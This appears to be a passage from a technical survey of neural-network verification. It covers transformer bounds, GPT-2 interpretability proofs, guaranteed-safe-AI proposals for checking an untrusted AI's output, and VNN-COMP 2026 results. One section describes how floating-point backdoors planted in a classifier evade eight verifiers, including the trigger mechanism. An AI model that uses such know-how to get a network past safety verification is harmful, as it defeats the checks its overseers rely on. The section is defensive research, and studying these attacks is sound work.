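*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the third row quickly for any number of tokens. To find the highest output, the method sorts the tokens by value, gives the top few their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every cut-off point. With K tokens, this takes K + 1 trials instead of the 2^K for trying every combination of extremes. The paper also proves that no method can give a tighter bound if it uses only a separate range for each score. The remaining gap, between 1.73 and 1.50, comes from ignoring that A's query and key depend on the same x.

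### Vision transformers

With the better softmax bound, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 77.8% of correctly classified images for a small transformer that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, compared with 20.3% using CROWN. Each image was cut into 16 patches, and the radius was 0.03. For all ten digits, the better bound raised the rate only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

More tokens also make certification harder. In trials on randomly generated attention problems at a radius of 0.02, the new bound certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens, 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. The problems didn't come from trained models, so the percentages don't predict results on those models, but language models often process thousands of tokens.

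The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 are also small. According to Ladner and colleagues, one has two layers and the other three, each with three attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel. They have about 70,000 parameters each and classify CIFAR-10 images with 59.78% and 62.21% accuracy. The queries allow each pixel to change by 1/255.

The designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which an attacker can influence. Batch normalisation uses averages fixed after training, so it is an affine layer when the network runs. This removes one difficulty of verifying an ordinary transformer.

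The same competition includes a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, so the number of parameters isn't the only obstacle. But some of that network's queries allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them much easier than queries where the whole image can change.

### Words as inputs

Text poses a problem that images don't, because words are discrete. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable choices, there are about a trillion versions. A verifier can't check them all individually, so it encloses their embeddings in a continuous set. Most points in that set correspond to no word, which is an example of the embedding gap described in the previous section.

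A common choice of input region is a small box around each word's embedding, but a proof over such a box may not cover replacing even one word. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow each entry of an embedding to change by 0.001 to 0.002, which they report is 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token.

The set can also come from actual rewordings, as in the safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP. Its designers took questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice, then made variants of each sentence by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turned the variants into vectors of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around them. The verifier must prove that a classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

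That classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,200 parameters. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, so a new rewording could have an embedding outside the box. It also does not cover the chatbot's answers. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, where a proof can rule out some missed requests.

Length is less of a problem for models that process one token at a time and store earlier input in a fixed-size state. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* describes a certificate for film-review classifiers. The certificate allows synonym changes at every position and covers any number of copies of a 1,024-token passage placed before the review.

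### Proofs about parts of GPT-2

Some recent work applies verification to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues study GPT-2's attention heads. Interpretability researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name, and both seemed to do the same job when the researchers examined inputs one at a time.

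Zhang and colleagues tested whether each head's main target stays the same when every embedding entry can change by up to 0.0005. They proved that it does on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. Their method represents sets with polynomials, so it can keep a product such as −x² exactly. In the worked example, the method would recover the true upper bound of 0 on A's score.

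Polynomials gain terms every time the network multiplies them, so for deeper layers Zhang and colleagues approximate the whole stack of layers by a linear function and add an error term. They call their results sound, but for GPT-2 as a whole they estimate this error from samples and double it as a precaution. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst error, so these results are closer to a statistical guarantee than to a proof.

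Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify a different kind of property in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers often interpret a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce a layer's activity using a small number of features that people can label. A safety auditor might then check whether a feature such as "cultivating a pathogen" is active. If the autoencoder reproduces the layer badly, the labels may mislead the auditor.

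For each layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff bounded the largest difference between the layer's activity and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it when words are replaced with synonyms. The bounds were large, particularly in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this was not just because the bounds were loose. Training the autoencoder with a verifier's bound in its loss, as in certified training, reduced the proved bound in layer 6 by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of sentences after a single synonym swap.

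These proofs apply to one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, according to Ladner and Althoff. They therefore build each layer's input set from activations seen in sampled sentences. They hope to join the proofs by showing that each block's output set fits inside the next block's input set. For layer 6, the sets they can handle are about a fifth of the size needed.

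### The 2023 survey of language-model safety

Xiaowei Huang, Wenjie Ruan and colleagues wrote the main survey that applies the vocabulary of verification to these models, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models through the Lens of Verification and Validation* (2023). They divide the problems into inherent limitations, deliberate attacks and unintended bugs, and consider four responses: searching for failures and evaluating models, verification, monitoring systems in use, and regulation and ethical use. Their chapter on verification relies mostly on methods developed for smaller text classifiers, because nobody had a sound method for a large language model.

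That diagnosis still holds, but the range of guarantees has widened. Earlier certificates against poisoned training data covered only classifiers, which choose one answer from a short list. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two properties for models that write text: stability, which rules out any change in the output, and validity, which rules out particular harmful changes. Validity is weaker but often closer to what a developer needs. *CluCERT* adapts randomised smoothing to prompts and filters out noisy copies whose meaning has drifted, giving a statistical guarantee like the one for images.

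In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and used it to argue that developers should keep monitoring and updating their systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about advanced AI without having to analyse billions of weights. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, propose three components:

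- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world and how uncertain those effects are;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The car in a crosswind from the previous section is a small example. Its world model limits how fast the wind can change and how wrong the sensor can be, its specification is that the car stays on the road, and Agda and Marabou together are the verifier.

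Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the boldest case for this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Testers can't expect to anticipate everything a system more capable than themselves might do, but a proof covers even the cases nobody thought of. Finding a proof may take great skill, but a short, simple program can check it. Since even a very clever AI can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, people could ask a powerful AI they don't trust to write a program together with a proof of its safety, and run the program only if the proof passes.

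In this scheme, the proof covers the software that the AI wrote, so the AI's own weights can remain unverified. Progress in writing software proofs therefore supports the scheme, even if progress on verifying transformers is slow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of formal verification that used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

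"Provable" has another meaning in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), where a cryptographic proof shows that a response came from the model that a company had committed to using. The proof can expose a secret switch to another model, but it doesn't show that the response is true or safe.

Critics accept that AI can find proofs, but argue that the world model and the specification are the hard part. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, and that the most serious threats involve physical systems too complex to model or measure well enough. For example, engineers might prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list. Proving that no approved sequence could harm anyone would require a reliable model of human biology. If that model is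 wrong, the machine can still be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who specialise in software verification, raise a similar concern about ordinary code. *The proof is in the spec* describes an engineer who had an AI model formalise a software kit and quickly obtained 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in that expertise being valued. But the collision-avoidance properties in the previous section support their argument, since one specification was too strict and another was narrower than its English description.

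Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a world model need not be complete. It can include wide margins of uncertainty, as the car's did, and a cautious specification can forbid anything the model doesn't cover. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people challenge them, whereas they often go unstated in safety claims based on testing. This reply is persuasive for a power grid or a factory, where engineers already have good models and can accept the drawbacks of refusing risky actions. It is much weaker for a general assistant that talks to people, because nobody has a formal model of how a conversation might lead to harm.

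The 123 libraries don't settle the dispute, because software is an unusually favourable case. A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does, so people verifying compiled code start with a precise world model. The results are good evidence that AI can make proofs easy to produce where such a model exists. They therefore support using proofs to secure the software around an AI system, such as its access controls, more strongly than using them to bound everything the system might cause people to do.

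## Competitions and benchmarks

Researchers who introduce a verifier usually test it on a few networks, often ones they assembled themselves. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, points out that several groups have therefore claimed state-of-the-art performance without comparing their methods directly. At VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that produced many of the results in earlier sections, every tool gets the same queries and runs on hardware of about equal cost.

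### How VNN-COMP scores a tool

An instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. Ladner and colleagues ran all the tools in the 2026 contest on rented Amazon machines. Each team could choose a machine with 64 processor cores or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor (GPU). Ten of the 13 tools used a GPU.

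A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a violation, and a wrong one loses 150. A timeout, a crash or "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total any tool earned on it and multiply by 100. A negative total counts as 0. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

On the benchmark SoundnessBench, for example, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances but got the other one wrong, which gave it 590 − 150 = 440 points. Vibecheck, a new tool, solved only 53 but made no mistakes, so it got 530 points. Vibecheck's score was therefore 100 and α,β-CROWN's was 83.

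Every benchmark counts equally, so a single instance counts for more in a small benchmark. The cersyve benchmark, which contains certificates for control systems, has 12 instances, while the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP has 1,080. Solving one more cersyve instance can add 90 times as much to a tool's score as solving one more safeNLP instance.

In 2021, VNN-COMP gave bonus points to the two fastest tools on each instance. A violation that a simple attack could find was worth 1 point instead of 10. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the first contest without a speed bonus. Speed now affects a tool's score only if the tool exceeds the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu query in 2026, PyRAT took 2.06 seconds and NNV took 98.3, and both earned 10 points.

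The 2024 contest was also the first with two tracks. The teams vote on the proposed benchmarks. The regular track contains those that at least half the teams support. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into the extended track, which has its own ranking.

### Growth since 2020

In 2020, the teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors, and the organisers named no winner. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes how the next two contests introduced common hardware, standard file formats and automatic evaluation. The table shows selected years.

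| Year | Tools | Scored benchmarks | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | No ranking |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN, VeriNet, ERAN and OVAL (tied) |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, VeriNet |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 regular, 9 extended | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 regular, 6 extended | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |

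An eighth team entered in 2025 but withdrew during the evaluation, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The largest network in the contest grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022. The 2022 network, the image classifier VGG16, was still the largest in 2026. Since 2022 the contest has grown mainly in the number and variety of its problems. The 2026 benchmarks include networks that control power grids, classify malware and predict when aircraft parts will wear out. These benchmarks contain 3,618 instances, of which 3,373 are in the regular track.

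The ACAS Xu benchmark allows a rare long-term comparison because it still uses the networks and properties from the 2017 Reluplex experiment. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, whereas Reluplex had spent 110 hours on one property without finishing. Some of that gain comes from GPUs, but a difference this large also reflects better algorithms.

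### The 2026 results

With 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows seven of the 13 tools.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Properties reported as proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
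| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 benchmarks. Its result is good evidence that linear bounds on a GPU, combined with branch and bound, work on a wide range of problems. It also earned the full 600 points in the extended track. That is weaker evidence about proofs, because in three of the six extended benchmarks every property turned out to be violated.

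Vibecheck finished only 65 points behind and incurred no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines established methods, including zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and optimised slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

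Vibecheck's result shows that experts working with an AI model can quickly build a verifier that competes with one developed by researchers at several universities over more than five years. It doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, because Bak had already developed another verifier, nnenum, and helps organise the competition. The task also suited an AI assistant, because public benchmarks and rival tools let the developers quickly check each change.

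PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses abstract interpretation with zonotopes. It came third, partly because it can handle many kinds of networks. Bright, from the University of Kent, came seventh. It accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so it entered 11 benchmarks, on which it scored 1000.5 to PyRAT's 995.4. Bright may therefore be worth considering for verifying an ordinary ReLU classifier, despite its lower overall rank.

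NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to 0. If it had returned "unknown" every time it was wrong, its total would have been about 1,866, putting it third, ahead of PyRAT.

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, another of the organisers. It runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if the bounds are too loose. It solved 46% of the instances without splitting any problem into cases or using a GPU.

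SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. In these benchmarks, a standard attack therefore finds most of the violations, but most of the proofs need more than a single pass of bounds. The overall figure of 46% also depends heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplied 823 of SuperSimple's 1,551 solved instances.

Kaulen also intended the tool to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 149 of the 150 instances in MalBeWare, the malware benchmark, so MalBeWare is no longer much use for measuring progress among the leading tools.

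### Comparisons outside the competition

Li and colleagues tested more than 20 approaches and measured the deterministic ones by certified accuracy on networks of different sizes. Complete verifiers did best on small networks but were too slow on larger ones, where most incomplete methods certified almost no images. Linear relaxations did best on the larger networks, but the accuracy they certified was still far below the networks' accuracy under a PGD attack.

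How a network was trained also affected the ranking. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, interval bounds and CROWN certified many images while other methods failed. The choice of networks for a benchmark can therefore influence which verifier looks best, even unintentionally.

Their leaderboard, which covers papers up to August 2022, includes results that a contest between verifiers would leave out. Its highest certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 was 40.06%, achieved by an ℓ∞-distance network, which needs no separate verifier. The best network at that radius in the 2026 certified-training benchmark reached 35.49%.

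König's thesis contains a version of *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, a study designed to show what a practitioner would get from existing tools. The study covers 79 image classifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each. Eight complete verifiers ran with their default settings and a limit of one hour per query. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

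König used four measures. Two are familiar: the number of instances solved and the average running time. The other two treat the verifiers as a team that solves an instance if any member does. A verifier's marginal contribution is the number of instances the team would lose without it:

marginal contribution of v = s(V) − s(V without v),

where s(V) is the number of instances that the set of verifiers V solves. This measure can be harsh. If two verifiers solve the same 100 instances and nothing else, each has a marginal contribution of 0. The Shapley value corrects for this by adding the verifiers to the team one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how many instances each one adds. In this example, each verifier adds 100 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

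The table gives the results for the three GPU verifiers at a radius of 0.012, on 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for each data set. β-CROWN here is an earlier version of α,β-CROWN. Within branch and bound, MN-BaB uses multi-neuron relaxations and BaDNB uses a dual method.

| Data set | Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 |
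| MNIST | MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 |
| MNIST | BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 |
| CIFAR-10 | β-CROWN | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| CIFAR-10 | MN-BaB | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| CIFAR-10 | BaDNB | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

On MNIST, β-CROWN solved the most queries, but every query it solved was also solved by at least one of the other two verifiers. BaDNB came last on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10. König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another and that none is best on everything.

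Running two tools can therefore work better than running one for longer. Among the CPU-based verifiers, Neurify solved 915 CIFAR-10 queries with a limit of one hour per query, and VeriNet solved 841. When each tool had half an hour per query, the two together solved 963.

Some of these differences come from software problems and are weak evidence about the algorithms. BaDNB failed on many MNIST queries because it didn't support the network's structure or stopped for unspecified technical reasons. The CIFAR-10 figures reflect the ability to find violations more than the ability to prove robustness, because 2,262 of the 2,364 queries that at least one GPU verifier solved had a counterexample.

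König also compared the tools at equal cost. The rented GPU machine cost 47 times as much per hour as the ordinary one, so the GPU verifiers had only about 77 seconds per query. They were still often the best value, but across nine radii, Marabou, which doesn't use a GPU, had the largest marginal contribution on ReLU networks for MNIST.

The 2026 competition results look less balanced than König's. α,β-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any other tool on all but two regular benchmarks. It trailed on the vision transformer benchmark and, by one instance, on TinyImageNet. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the tools have changed since König's experiments and their developers prepared them for the contest.

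### What the scores leave out

The best tool in the regular track, α,β-CROWN, has little room to improve because it solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. According to the Relusplitter benchmark proposal, many existing instances are either too easy or too hard to separate modern verifiers. Relusplitter makes instances harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons.

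For example, a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Even so, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter instances in 2026.

The best tools have many settings, and choosing them well takes expertise. In their 2023 review, Brix and colleagues note that teams may tune their tools for each benchmark and, in practice, for each network. Fifteen of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 date from 2022 to 2024, so returning teams had plenty of time to tune for them. The scores show what developers can achieve with their own tools, and a new user may get much worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning. If so, its score is a better guide to what a new user can expect.

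Tuning also makes it hard to measure progress from year to year, because a tool optimised for one set of benchmarks may do badly on another. The 2023 review suggested keeping one difficult benchmark in every later contest. Three years later, Ladner and colleagues still list benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas for the future.

The contest also differs from ordinary use. The organisers restart each tool for every instance, whereas a user often has many questions about one network and could reuse work between them. A user might also want a tool to stop early on a query it is unlikely to solve, but the contest does not penalise tools for running until the time limit.

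The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. This doesn't explain its victory, because it also had the top score on the other 17. On the seven, Vibecheck scored slightly higher than α,β-CROWN, with 646 points to 644. But PyRAT earned 84% of the possible points on the other 17 benchmarks and only 54% on these seven. The seven may be harder in general, or may suit methods like those of the team that proposed them.

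The team also filtered some instances with its own methods. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. For the vision transformers, it also removed those for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation. Filtering keeps tools from spending time on easy queries, but the share of instances solved is then not a certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN's 80% on CIFAR-100 applies only to the images left after filtering. Filtering also helps explain why SuperSimple, which depends on CROWN and α-CROWN, proved no properties in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks.

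α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG16 instances, in which the part of the input that can change ranges from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. When only one pixel can change, most neurons in the first layers receive fixed inputs, so the verifier has far less uncertainty to track despite the network's size.

Three other benchmarks include networks with tens of millions of parameters but few inputs. The largest network in the image-generation benchmark has 68 million parameters and five inputs. The networks in the benchmark for database and video systems have up to 37 million parameters and at most 308 inputs. The third benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, has networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero.

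When a network has few inputs, a tool may be able to score well without analysing it. SobolBox, which only searches for violations, earned full marks on TLLVerifyBench and on an aircraft-taxiing benchmark with four inputs. Most of those marks came from "unsat" answers that it had not proved.

**Benchmarks without known violations.** ACT, from the University of New South Wales, came tenth overall but reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as proved. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT may have made an advance on transformers, but its score isn't enough to show that. The filter had removed the images with known violations, and no tool found a new one, so a program that answered "unsat" to every query would also have got a perfect score.

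## Errors in verifiers, and proofs that can be checked

A verifier with no recorded errors in VNN-COMP may still be unsound, because the other tools may have missed the counterexamples. Bugs in its code or rounding in its own calculations can make its results wrong. A result can also be correct for the network the verifier analysed but not for the program that runs.

### The network that runs

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the program that runs rounds at every step. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits. Just above 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, the 32-bit format can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

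(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic both equal 1. They also equal 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, which has the same problem at 2⁵³.

Every neuron adds up a list of terms, and ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't necessarily fix the order of addition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that the same file can therefore give different outputs on different machines. The differences are usually tiny, but whoever chooses the weights can make them larger. Let D be the first sum above, and change the output of the small network from y to y + 1 − D. In exact arithmetic D = 1, so the output is still y, which never exceeds 2, and a verifier can correctly prove the limit of 2.5. A 32-bit program that adds from left to right gets D = 0, so its output at (1, 0) is 3.

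### Attacks on verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes two attacks from 2021. Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point error could invalidate a verifier's robustness claims, but their attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused numerical errors in the verifier's integer-programming solver. Szász and colleagues tried the second attack on the verifiers in their study. It fooled three that rely on optimisation, but not the tools that only propagate bounds.

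Szász and colleagues exploit the difference between the network computed in real numbers and the deployed program. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could give. Interval arithmetic is theoretically sound because it rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. But it adds the terms in one order, and the program may use another. Szász and colleagues prove that if the program may use any order, there are always inputs and orders for which the interval misses a possible output. Zonotopes and linear bounds have the same problem, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

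A verifier avoids the problem if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Otherwise, it needs the smallest and largest results that any order can produce. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these is NP-hard, and they proved that simple rules, such as adding from largest to smallest, can fail.

A looser bound is easier to compute. A standard result in numerical analysis says that the rounding error of a sum of n terms, added in any order, is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit floating-point numbers. For D this gives about 4, which covers the actual error of 1. A verifier could compute this bound for every sum and widen the sum's range by that much, though the extra width would accumulate from layer to layer.

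Szász and colleagues added small groups of weights that work like D to an MNIST classifier. Each group detects either the precision or the order of addition and, when triggered, makes the network misclassify. Accuracy is 98.11% normally and 0.11% when the backdoor is active. They ran the order-based networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran eight verifiers on the networks, with 100 test images each.

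| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The precision it was built for | All eight |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | None |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order, hardest | None | All eight |

The other four verifiers were DeepPoly, DeepZ and their refined versions, RefinePoly and RefineZono. Szász and colleagues attribute these verifiers' success on the harder backdoor to luck, since the verifiers' intervals may have been wider. In PyTorch on a GPU, the first order-based network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

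The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, 64-bit rounding loses every 1 and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic gives a range that includes 0 only if it adds 2⁵³ first or second. None of the eight environments used an order that triggered this backdoor, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, because nobody can list every order a complex system might use.

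These results are strong evidence that a proof from any of these verifiers gives no protection against a malicious supplier of networks. They are weaker evidence against proofs about honestly trained networks, which are unlikely to contain such sums by accident. For honestly trained networks, the main risk is that a property holds by a margin smaller than the rounding error. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier.

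### Verifying the code instead

Another approach is to verify the network's source code with general software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of these tools on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One program tests SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), the activation function from the second section. Its 32-bit version can decrease when the input increases. For example, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994.

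With 15 minutes per program, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. The rest were inconclusive. They solved 42% of the single-layer programs but fewer than 10% in each category of complete networks. In the two categories of networks taken from VNN-COMP, they solved 3% of one and none of the other.

CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but was wrong on another 121. ESBMC solved 162 without an error. The researchers who ran the study also help develop ESBMC, though they used its competition version unchanged. Of the 225 wrong answers from all eight tools, 215 were false alarms and only 10 declared an unsafe program safe. For neural networks, these tools can't yet replace verifiers that reason about real numbers.

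The benchmark also helped to fix a bug in the verifier ESBMC. The bug was in an unrelated algorithm and caused one earlier version to give 295 wrong answers on these programs. It went unnoticed until the researchers released the first edition of the benchmark, after which the number of wrong answers fell to zero.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one in the regular track.

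| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) and 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) and three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Some of the errors counted are much more serious than others. A false "unsat" means the tool has declared an unsafe network safe. A "sat" with an invalid counterexample may be a false alarm, or the tool may have found a real violation and recorded it incorrectly.

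Agate probably isn't the worst case of unsoundness, despite its 955 penalties. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples produced invalid ones, and that he has since fixed it. On safeNLP, Agate's 661 penalties almost match the 662 violations the best tools found, which suggests that it detected nearly all of them but recorded them incorrectly. The competition report gives no cause for the other tools' errors, so NeuralSAT's 94 penalties could be more serious than Agate's 955.

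### Benchmarks with known answers

On most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answer when no tool finds a violation. SAT ReLU avoids this problem because its networks encode the 3-SAT formulas described in the first section, and its designer knows in advance whether each formula is satisfiable. But it tests only one kind of network, with a single hidden layer and at most 100 inputs.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on trained networks with planted counterexamples. Many verifiers run a quick attack before they try to prove anything, so an easily found counterexample would never test the proof stage. *SoundnessBench* therefore trains each network to be wrong at a few chosen points and robust almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks miss those points. The benchmark has 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, which include vision transformers and use several activation functions.

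In the version for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every instance had a counterexample, so any "unsat" result probably meant a bug. The 2026 version also seems to include properties that hold, since five tools each reported 14 of the 60 as proved. The best tools can now find most of the planted violations. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, while PyRAT found 7. But the competition version uses only two networks with simple layers, so it can't reveal bugs in how a tool handles more complex ones, such as attention.

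### Stricter checks on counterexamples

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem. For example, the small network satisfies y ≤ 2 for every allowed input. But if the checker let inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) would give 2.0002 and count as a violation. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another received credit for refuting it.

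In 2026 the submitted input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had answered "unsat" lost points. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the input still received full points, but its answer could not count against other tools.

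This prevents a tool from losing points for a correct proof because of a rounding error, but tools that give contradictory answers can still both earn points. For the property y ≤ 2, a tool that answers "unsat" is correct, but a tool that submits (1, 0) as a counterexample still gets full points, because y is exactly 2 there, which is close enough to a violation. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a result very close to the limit may depend on the software version that the organisers chose.

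### Certificates for "unsat"

Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that proving them correct is usually infeasible. A verifier can instead produce, with each "unsat" answer, a certificate that a much smaller program checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splits.

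The certificate copies the verifier's tree of cases. Each leaf of the tree is a case that the verifier ruled out using linear constraints alone, and it comes with a list of multipliers, or Farkas coefficients. By Farkas's lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them adds up to an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the test for constraints Av ≤ b and multipliers λ:

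λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0.

The first condition keeps the inequalities pointing the right way, the second makes every variable cancel, and the third makes the remaining statement impossible.

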